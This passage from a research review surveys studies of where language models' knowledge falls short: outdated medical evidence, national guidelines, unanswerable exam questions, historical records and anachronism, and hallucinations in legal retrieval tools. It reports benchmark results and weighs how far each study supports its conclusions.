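|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |

Six of the eight models agreed more with the old verdicts than with the new ones. The differences are hard to interpret, however, because most models scored close to the F1 of about 33 expected from guessing at random among three verdicts.

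The mix of verdicts also changed, so a model that always answered "supported" would match 43% of the newest verdicts and 30% of the old ones. Some of the apparent preference for new or old conclusions may therefore be a tendency to give one answer more often, whatever the research found.

The trend across all 16,501 questions is stronger evidence. Vladika and colleagues averaged the scores of five models by the year of the review. The average for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before it. The models' training data ran to about 2023, so the cutoff can't explain why scores dropped for reviews from as early as 2017.

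They attribute this to older reviews having had longer to spread. They searched Dolma, which they describe as OLMo 2's training corpus, for the title of every review in their dataset. They found every title, but those of older reviews generally appeared more often. A new conclusion can therefore be hard for a model to recall even when it is in the corpus.

Outdated pages can have much the same effect as a gap when they outnumber current ones. If 100 pages repeat the 2011 conclusion about antibiotics and five repeat the 2019 one, the old conclusion is 20 times as common. In the experiments on knowledge overshadowing, imbalances of that size often made models give the more common answer even when the question contained a detail that should have ruled it out. Here that detail would be a date, which people rarely include when they ask about a treatment.

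OLMo 2, the only model whose corpus the researchers searched, does not fit this account very well, because it agreed better with the new verdicts than with the old ones. Frequency may explain the general decline since 2016 but not which verdict a model gives on a particular question.

Repeated sampling is unlikely to expose these errors, or others that a model makes consistently. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models and found that disagreement between answers revealed arbitrary errors but missed confident errors that the models repeated.

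### National and subscription guidance

Medical advice also differs between countries, which may prefer different drugs or set different thresholds for a diagnosis. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on such differences using *BMJ Best Practice*, a subscription reference for clinicians that has US and international editions.

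Software compared the two editions on 82 topics and wrote 731 short patient cases for which the editions recommended different care. The Gemini models scored worse when judged by the international guidance than by the US guidance. The grader was itself a Gemini model, although the researchers had calibrated it against doctors' ratings.

The gap may exist because the models learned less of the international guidance, or because they learned both versions and used the American one, as chatbots often do with law. The test also provides little evidence about small countries, because the international edition draws on major guidelines from Britain, the rest of Europe and elsewhere, including the United States. An island's health ministry might recommend a different antibiotic because of local drug resistance and publish that advice only in a circular to its clinics.

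Another 630 cases tested recommendations that the US edition had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Some of these changes probably came after the models' training data ended, so the new advice may have been missing from the data rather than outnumbered in it. Web search improved scores by 4.6 points on the updated guidance and 4.2 points on the international guidance. Giving the models the right guideline helped far more, which suggests that they could often apply the advice once they had it.

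The contribution of paywalls is less clear. *BMJ Best Practice* requires a subscription, but it summarises guidelines that are often free. *Position* (2026) notes that many medical language models have guidelines in their training data, and *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) used guidelines downloaded from the websites of national bodies in Japan, Australia, Britain and elsewhere. When Fan and colleagues added opted-out medical publishers' text back into a small model's training data, its scores rose by only about two points. A better test of paywalls would compare subscriber-only advice with free advice of the same age on similar topics.

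Models with these gaps can still help doctors with more typical cases. In the Google study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for cases based on US guidance. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians saw an AI model's recommendations, mainly because they left out fewer steps.

### Missing and unknowable answers

Medical exam questions always include a right answer, so they can't show whether a model would notice if there were none. Griot and colleagues built MetaMedQA in 2025 to test this. It has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, mostly in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Besides the usual four options, each question offers "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" (*Medmarks*, 2026). Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lack the self-knowledge that reliable medical reasoning needs.

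The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162. Some of these are malformed. Another 100 of the questions without a medical answer concern the Glianorex, an organ that Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented, along with textbooks about it, to separate memorised knowledge from reasoning. Like the invented disease names in PhantomBench, it can't have a real entry in any medical source.

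In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026). The model got 82.7% of all questions right, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct answer. These figures imply that about 148 of its 237 errors were on those 162 questions, and that its error rate on the rest was about 7%.

The model's confidence gave little warning of its errors, as its stated probability was at least 0.9 for 180 of the 237 wrong answers. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, gave a probability that high for only 48 of its 346 errors. Despite this better calibration, Jev was not much better at identifying unknowable questions, and selected "I don't know" for just 10.5% of them.

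Better calibration did not help select reliable answers. When each model kept roughly the half of its answers in which it was most confident, both models were about 94% accurate on those answers. Selection depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, and GPT-6 Sol ranked them well enough even though its confidence percentages were too high.

An older model, GPT-5.5, did far better at admitting ignorance in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026). It recognised 56.2% of the unknowable questions and 67.8% of those whose answer was "None of the above". The prompt may explain much of the difference, because it also told the model to judge whether it needed more information, which could have directed it to gaps in the question. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked only for an answer and probabilities. GPT-5.5 was still highly confident in its wrong answers on average.

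The wording of the option to abstain matters too. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to questions in three medical tests with a way to abstain. On the hardest test, which used real cases from the journal *JAMA*, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" over three wrong diagnoses about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases when that was the option, and "I need assistance" in 20%. Picking at random among the four options would give 25%.

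Across the 17 models tested, larger ones were better at finding the right answer when it was listed, but improved less at rejecting a list without it. Having the models write out their reasoning raised the abstention rate by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

These tests probably overstate how recklessly models would answer in conversation. Exam questions nearly always include the right answer among the options, so it makes sense for a model to pick the most plausible one. A patient describing symptoms doesn't provide a list of options, but may suggest a diagnosis and ask whether it is right. A model that tends to choose from the options it is given could then accept that diagnosis instead of considering a disease nobody had mentioned.

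### Patients whom research has neglected

For some questions, the gap is in the research itself. Trials often leave out pregnant women, and many medicines have had little testing in children. The evidence in the 2011 review of antibiotics for children was too weak for a conclusion. In Vladika and colleagues' dataset, 6,878 of the 16,501 questions (42%) have the verdict "not enough information".

More training text can't answer a medical question if nobody has run the trial needed to answer it. Such questions lie outside the universal knowledge boundary described earlier. A model that abstains because it can't recall an answer is right to abstain, but for the wrong reason. The useful reply tells a patient that researchers don't know. A model can give that reply only if it has learned that the evidence is inconclusive, and its training data may not contain that fact.

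Models often fail to recognize inconclusive evidence, even when they are given it. In PubMedQA, a model reads a study's abstract without its conclusion and answers a question about it with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only 25.5% of the 55 questions where that was the right answer. A doctor asking about a drug in pregnancy could therefore get a firm yes or no based on an inconclusive study.

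## History: thin records and present-day assumptions

Some historical questions have no answer because nobody kept a record. Many others have answers that exist only on paper in an archive, but language models learn about the past from digitised text, much of it recent. When a model lacks a fact about an earlier period, it may fill the gap with what is usual today.

### Why so little old text reaches a corpus

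Text printed before digital publishing has to be scanned page by page and converted into digital text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.7% of the tokens, while parliamentary debates and court proceedings supplied under 0.5%. The collection is mostly American and British, so the minutes of a colonial district council would be missing even if they were in English.

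Scanned text is also full of errors. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model they trained only on English text from before 1931. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". With the same computing power, models trained on text from optical character recognition (OCR) achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems built on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

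Copyright restricts the supply of later text. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published up to then. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Chronologic* that the supply of old text available for training peaks in the century before that date. Most books and newspapers from the decades after 1930 are still under copyright and were not first published on the web.

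Far more modern writing than earlier writing is also available in digital form. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but FineWeb alone holds 15 trillion tokens of web pages. A model may therefore learn about a Victorian strike mainly from modern writers who already know how it ended.

### Expert questions about 600 societies

The broadest test of historical recall is *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024). It uses a database that historians and research assistants built from over 2,700 scholarly references. The database has 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies, mostly from the Neolithic period to the Industrial Revolution. For each question, the model must say whether a feature, such as writing, was "present", "absent", "inferred present"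 or "inferred absent" in a society at a given time. A correct answer therefore also depends on whether historians have direct evidence.

Because "present" is correct for 47% of the questions, a model could score well by always choosing it. Hauser and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for each of the four possible answers and averaged the results, which puts guessing at 25%. The seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history.

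| Questions about | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 41.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 35.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 37.3% |
| 8000 to 6000 BCE | 55.3% | 47.8% |
| 500 BCE to 1 BCE | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| 1500 to 2000 CE | 38.7% | 36.5% |

A coverage gap would explain the low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. It fits the other results less well, because people have written a great deal about Europe and the last five centuries. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models cope with the limited knowledge we have of early societies but struggle with the complexity of later ones. Early societies may also be easier to guess about. A model can guess without a source that a village in 7000 BCE probably had no professional judges, but a question about an eighteenth-century kingdom's courts requires knowledge of that kingdom. The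 test can't separate these explanations from coverage, because it doesn't measure how often each fact appears in training text. It also doesn't let models abstain or record their confidence.

Scores for newer models on this benchmark are hard to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a public record of models' answers to the benchmark, lists seven models, led by Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 review *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that researchers had not systematically compared reasoning models with other models on historical tasks.

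### Polish school exams

Newer models do very well on school history. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams from 2023 to 2025, which combine short answers about supplied sources with an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%.

On the short questions, the top two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, got 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. Scores varied most on the twentieth century, including the communist period.

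Many of the remaining errors concerned order and dating. When asked which of three documents was the oldest, models recognised the documents but often put them in the wrong order. On other questions they named the right people but placed them in the wrong period. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the main problem on the hardest questions is an inability to reason within a period, rather than missing facts. That is plausible for an exam that supplies much of the material, but such an exam is weak evidence of how models handle records that never reached a textbook. The exam papers and their official answers are also online, so the models may have trained on them.

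### Writing from inside a period

Underwood and colleagues tested whether models can answer questions as someone in a given historical period would have. They took 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, avoiding famous authors. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897 or a history by an Indian nationalist from 1922.

For simple questions, an answer passes if a Claude model judges it at least as good as the original text's answer. For harder questions, the Claude model compares the answer with authentic passages and with weaker alternatives. Underwood and colleagues scaled the scores from these comparisons so that an authentic passage averages 90. The table shows some of the results.

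| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing for a given context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 |
| talkie, chat version | 22.6 | 32.9 |

The knowledge scores are for fairly well-documented facts, such as the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. Recall of obscure details was far worse. To check for memorisation, Underwood and colleagues removed names from 60 passages in 16 of the books and asked four models, including GPT-5.4, to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

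Hindsight is one source of error in the writing tasks. One task was to describe how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have compared rifled guns with the new large smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which implies that it knew which kind would win. The answer scored 16 out of 100. Telling a model to forget the future does not reliably prevent this error. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge can still affect the answer, especially when that knowledge is only causally linked to the question.

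Newer models imitate the style of a given decade well but tend to exaggerate it. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would not have, and their female characters are too pious. The models can often spot these faults. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside the authentic text, the models picked the authentic text 71 to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the same model to check its answer could therefore catch some anachronisms, although a historian would rarely have an authentic answer for comparison.

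The benchmark also includes 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the viewpoint of a radio textbook published in 1924, about two decades before such antennas existed. The correct answer is "insufficient information". Underwood and colleagues don't report a separate score for these questions, but they are among the 234 in the knowledge column. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 in that column, which means about nine errors, so it must have got at least 85% of the 62 right. But the prompt included instructions on when to give this answer, and a student asking about the past probably wouldn't include them.

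### Estimating temperatures from old chronicles

Models can also misjudge the past when given a historical source. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German, from chronicles, newspapers and official records dating from 1500 to 2000. For each quotation, the models rated how warm the month had been for its time and place, from −3 to +3. The researchers then subtracted climate historians' ratings from the models' ratings.

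In all six models, this difference rose with the date of the quotation, by between 0.13 points per century (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Gemini's estimates were 0.33 points too cold for the sixteenth century and 1.01 too warm for 1900 to 1949. Five of the models were too cold on average before 1800 and too warm afterwards, so the paper's subtitle, *LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth*, fits only the later centuries. The effect is small, as the quotation's date explains 1 to 5% of the variation in the errors.

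Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models apply present-day assumptions about climate. To test this, they removed explicit dates from the quotations and reran four of the models. The trend hardly changed, which they take as support for their explanation. But if a model assumed modern warmth whatever the date, its estimates should be too warm by a similar amount in every century. A bias that grows over time suggests that something else in the text matters, such as the type of source or, as Creanga and Dinu acknowledge, changes in what people meant by a severe frost. Also, only the quotations from before 1900 were balanced between cold, neutral and warm months.

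The study is therefore good evidence of a systematic error but weak evidence about its cause. It did not measure confidence, since each model returned a single number. A historian who checked only whether the estimates rose and fell with the experts' ratings could miss the error. On twentieth-century quotations, Gemini's estimates had a correlation of 0.32 with those ratings, the same as a simple word-count method, but their average error was nearly twice as large.

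### Models for which the modern world is missing

Models trained only on old text have the opposite problem from most models, because their developers deliberately left out everything recent. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 books, newspapers, patents, case law and other text.

The language model talkie, which has no training data from after 1930, fills the gap with the world described in older texts. Asked to describe 2026, it predicted a Europe of a billion people and steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but added that "the spark may be applied at any moment". These questions were about the future from talkie's standpoint, so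 it could imitate the many cautious predictions in old books.

Luo and colleagues tested talkie and several similar models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. For events before its cutoff, talkie's chat version gave the right year and some correct detail 34.5% of the time. The version without chat training did so 2.9% of the time, so the model had apparently stored many facts that it could not produce without further training. For events after the cutoff, the chat version gave no fully correct answers. Luo and colleagues did not report how many of these failures were invented accounts and how many were admissions of ignorance. That breakdown would measure confident error cleanly, since the training data should exclude these events by design.

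The gap does appear in the models' token probabilities. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable short descriptions of events were under each model. For the models trained on old text, improbability rose for events around the cutoff and stayed higher for later ones, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it was flat. Some of the rise may come from unfamiliar words, since talkie would assign a low probability to a description of a space flight even if the event were invented.

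Text written after a model's cutoff date can still end up in its training data. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt was president in 1936. Luo and colleagues' model, with a cutoff of 1913, had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a long-running publication that a library had catalogued under the year it began.

The best evidence that the training text causes these differences comes from a second model that Levine and colleagues trained on FineWeb, with the same design and computing power as talkie. The web-trained model did better on standard knowledge tests, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

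Talkie did better than the web-trained model on questions about 1831 to 1930. Underwood and colleagues measured which of several possible answers each model assigned the highest probability. Before chat training, talkie assigned it to the authentic answer on 44.0% of the knowledge questions, compared with 34.1% for the web-trained model. For missing phrases and sentences, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%, although period style helps talkie there.

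However, models can also learn about the past in ways other than training on old text. When models answered in their own words, GPT-6 Astra scored more than four times as high as talkie on knowledge.

### Invented archival references

A reference to an archival document usually names the archive, collection, box and file. A model can fill in this regular format like a template, as small models did with references to published papers. Archival files should be even harder to recall than papers, because a council's file from 1887 may appear in only one catalogue and one historian's footnotes, while a well-known paper appears in thousands of reference lists. None of the history tests described here asked models for archival references, so they don't measure how often models get them wrong.

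False references to archival documents are harder to disprove than invented papers. Anyone can search an index of published research for a title. But an archive's catalogue may describe a collection only as forty boxes of correspondence, so a document that isn't listed could still exist, and someone has to look through the boxes. The document may also be real but wrongly described, as often happens with citations in court filings. A historian who can't travel to the archive may have no quick way to check.

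### Missing facts and disputed interpretations

An answer about the past can also look wrong because historians disagree. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, asked 13 models about 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. Models had to answer "yes" or "no", not "It depends". The share of answers that stayed the same across all four runs ranged from 75% in English and Hungarian to 81% in Russian.

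Answers to some statements differed greatly by language. Those in Hungarian often departed from the overall consensus on whether Transylvania was mostly Romanian in 1918, and those in Russian often departed from it on whether Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". Cocu and colleagues attribute this to national narratives in the training text, but they did not examine any corpus.

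Only some of the statements can be checked against records. Population records bear directly on who lived in Transylvania, so a model could be wrong about that. No document could settle whether the Treaty of Trianon, which reduced Hungary's territory in 1920, was an injustice. Inconsistent answers to that question are therefore not evidence of a coverage gap, and a model that always said "yes" would look confident about something that isn't a matter of fact. A good answer to such a question would set out the main positions and the evidence for each, but the prompt ruled that out.

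Governments also dispute facts that the evidence settles. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tests models on events with both a true and a revisionist version, such as the Kyshtym nuclear disaster, which Soviet officials either ignored or called a small industrial accident. If the false version dominates the available text, a model may repeat it even though an accurate account exists.

Grading can also reward fluent writing over historical judgement. Some of the Polish essay topics required candidates to argue against a statement, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two-thirds of its attempts. Across all the models, essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much more detailed marking, with 10,891 separate criteria for its 400 questions on China's imperial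 examinations. Such marking can give credit for how an answer handles evidence, even where historians would accept more than one conclusion.

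## Supplying the missing material: retrieval, licences and further training

A developer can let a model look up missing material when someone asks a question, or train the model further on that material. Either may require a licence from whoever owns the text.

### How retrieval moves the gap

In retrieval, software first searches a collection for passages related to the question, either by matching keywords or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then places the best passages in the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them and from what it learned in training. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to answering with an open book instead of a closed one.

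With retrieval, the model can look up the statute that the tenant on the small island asks about, so its answer no longer depends on how often that statute appeared in the pretraining corpus. The collection it searches may also lack the statute, but that gap is much easier to see, because a legal database can list which islands' statutes it holds and up to what date. Nobody can make such a list for a model's weights.

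The system can answer correctly from its documents only if the collection holds the statute, the search finds it, the version is right for the place and date, and the model reads it correctly. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the other 34% of cases, the model may still answer from memory or from the wrong document, and the tenant may not notice.

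### Where retrieval fails

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested what happens when a collection lacks the needed document by removing the passages that supported the answers to 1,200 questions. A system with a standard hybrid search declined to answer 76.7% of the questions and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 12.8%. When the language model instead wrote searches for exact words, the system declined 82.8% and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 8.3%. The paper's explanation is that repeated failures to find an exact term suggest the evidence is missing, while hybrid search may still return something related. For a question about a tenant's rights, that could be a neighbouring country's tenancy act.

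A search can miss a relevant document even when the collection holds it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar.

*The search finds a document from the wrong place or date.* Lexis+ AI also presented a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A repealed tenancy act may be worded almost exactly like the current one, so a search that matches similar wording can't identify which is in force. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should therefore count an authority as support only if it applies in the relevant jurisdiction, court and period.

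*The model misreads the right document.* Westlaw's research tool described a US Supreme Court decision as holding that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about property in the online game Second Life as the court's ruling.

### Legal research tools in 2024

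These examples come from the best-known test of commercial legal tools. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions about US law and registered them publicly beforehand, so that they could not later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

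Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They labelled refusals and correct answers without citations "incomplete". Another grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, of all answers | 65% | 42% | 19% |
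| Incomplete, of all answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated, of all answers | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Search missed the best sources, of hallucinations | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, of hallucinations | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning, of hallucinations | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The last three rows overlap because an answer can go wrong for several reasons at once. The researchers also had to infer these reasons, since they could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages the model received. Westlaw's errors came mostly from reasoning, so a larger collection would have fixed few of them.

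Practical Law had a low hallucination rate partly because it often did not give a full answer. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases or statutes. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). That comparison may make the legal tools look better than they are, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The questions were also deliberately hard, so none of these rates measures how often lawyers encountered errors in ordinary work.

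All the rates are now old. The researchers saw Lexis+ AI's answers change even during the study, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have since been updated.

### Newer tests in the United States and Luxembourg

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two platforms' newer features for surveying the law of all 50 US states at once. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling.

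Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the answer key but also reported many that did not exist, for example by treating a rule on child support debts as one on food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws in the key. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

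STARA, a tool that some of the researchers had helped build, scored 83%. When the researchers checked its 181 apparent false alarms, they found that 135 were real laws the government lawyers had missed, which raised its score to 92%. That score isn't comparable with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%, which the researchers did not correct in the same way. In a partial check, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were real laws, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI, so a full correction would probably not have closed the gap. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, which forced the researchers to cut most of the context.

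STARA's errors illustrate the earlier failure points. It missed some rules that exist only in regulations, because it searched only statutes, and others because its keyword filter did not cover a state's wording. It also reported a formula that is still in Michigan's code but applies only to claims from before October 2000.

The closest test to the island's tenancy law uses the civil code of Luxembourg, a small country. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models and asked 168 questions in French about the code and 149 in English about the European Union's data protection regulation. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any claim that the evidence did not support.

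With keyword search, GPT-5 had a rate of 8.3% on the Luxembourg code and 20.1% on the much more widely discussed EU regulation. Its answers on the regulation contained more than twice as many claims, and the share of unsupported claims was similar, at 1.2% for the code and 1.5% for the regulation. This suggests that a strong model can work from a small country's law about as well as from widely discussed law once it has the text. With the same search, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse on the code (45.8%) than on the regulation (29.5%).

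These rates are rough. A stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, gives GPT-5 a higher rate on the Luxembourg code (16.6%). That should be impossible if both counts used the same labels. Questions written from a legal expert's viewpoint generally produced fewer errors than those written from an ordinary citizen's, so a tenant might see more errors than average.

### Citations that do not support the claim

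In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) removed the search step to test reading alone. They gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. For each claim, the models had to say whether the decision supported it, contradicted it or did not address it.

The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. They were therefore much better at detecting contradictions than missing information. The hardest unaddressed claims added a plausible precedent that the court never cited. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, accepted 3.7%. Gemini 3 Flash also helped to build the test, which may have given it an advantage.

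Some of these errors occurred because the models drew on law learned in training as well as the text of the decision. One claim described a case as an appeal about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the statute number, but most models matched it to the offence and marked the claim as supported. Counting this as an error is harsh, since the description was accurate. Filling in details this way would be more dangerous on the island, because the law in the models' training data comes mostly from other countries.

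Only eight claims fooled all seven models, so a second model can catch many errors. Demir tried this on the test with missing legal holdings. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions. When the system accepted its answer only if a small decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

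### Documents that are not enough

Retrieved documents can also make a model less likely to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible answer to the question. Because the answer need not be true, software can apply the definition without an answer key, but a repealed tenancy act would count as sufficient.

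Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when it had no documents and on 52% when it had them. Part of that drop is desirable, because documents let a model answer more questions correctly. But models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100% to 18.6%, which is harder to interpret because abstaining on every question is probably a response to the prompt rather than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

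Unanswerable questions give cleaner evidence, since no document could justify answering them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that web search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% less accurate at abstaining on unanswerable ones. The harm was greatest for questions that left out necessary context, such as a tenant's question that doesn't name the island.

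The effect on confidence depends on what is wrong with the documents. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to ten found by search. Accuracy and certainty both fell on two of three tests, so the lower certainty gave some warning of the errors. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), however, one misleading passage in three was enough to make two models more confident and more likely to abandon a correct answer they could already give. A neighbouring jurisdiction's tenancy act is more like a misleading passage than a random one, so retrieving it could turn an uncertain guess about the island into a confident error.

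Even relevant documents don't always help. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports that when models that had not yet been instruction-tuned were given relevant documents with hard questions, 35.6% of their answers were still wrong. The paper concludes that retrieval helps least where a model's own knowledge is weakest. However, Joren and colleagues note that a document can be called "relevant" just for being on the right topic, so some of these documents may not have contained the answer.

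A system that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers. The strongest models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient documents, often from memory. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to show. This raised the share of correct answers among those shown by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that on the RefusalBench benchmark, models working from documents were often either overconfident or overcautious.

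### What a licence adds

A licence can allow a developer to train a model on a text, to let the model search it, or both. Training on one copy of a drug reference may achieve little, because a model's recall of a fact depends on how many documents repeat it. A model that can search the reference can use it the first time a doctor asks a question it covers.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters control two of the largest legal databases, so their tools give some idea of what full access can achieve. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues found the LexisNexis claim true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. In marketing for their 50-state surveys, quoted by Afane and colleagues, the companies promised "current and thorough findings"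 from Westlaw and weeks of research "in minutes" from Lexis+ AI.

None of these tests compared the same tool with and without its publisher's content, so they can't isolate the effect of a licence on errors. The closest comparison is between Westlaw's 2024 tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4 and had a hallucination rate of 33%, and GPT-4 alone, which had a rate of 43%, but the two also had different instructions. In the 50-state test, STARA used only the text of state codes and did better than both commercial tools, which suggests that access was not the main obstacle.

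The medical evidence is also indirect. In Google's test with the subscription reference *BMJ Best Practice*, giving Gemini models the right guideline helped much more than letting them search the web. This supports giving models the right text, whether or not it requires a licence. A licence can't supply a text the publisher doesn't hold, such as a circular that an island's health ministry sent only to its clinics.

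### Further training on specialist text

Further training can make a model much more accurate in a specialist field. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis in Rare Diseases*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe building RareSeek-R1 from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained it first on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including hospital records, guidelines, published case reports and synthetic cases, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning.

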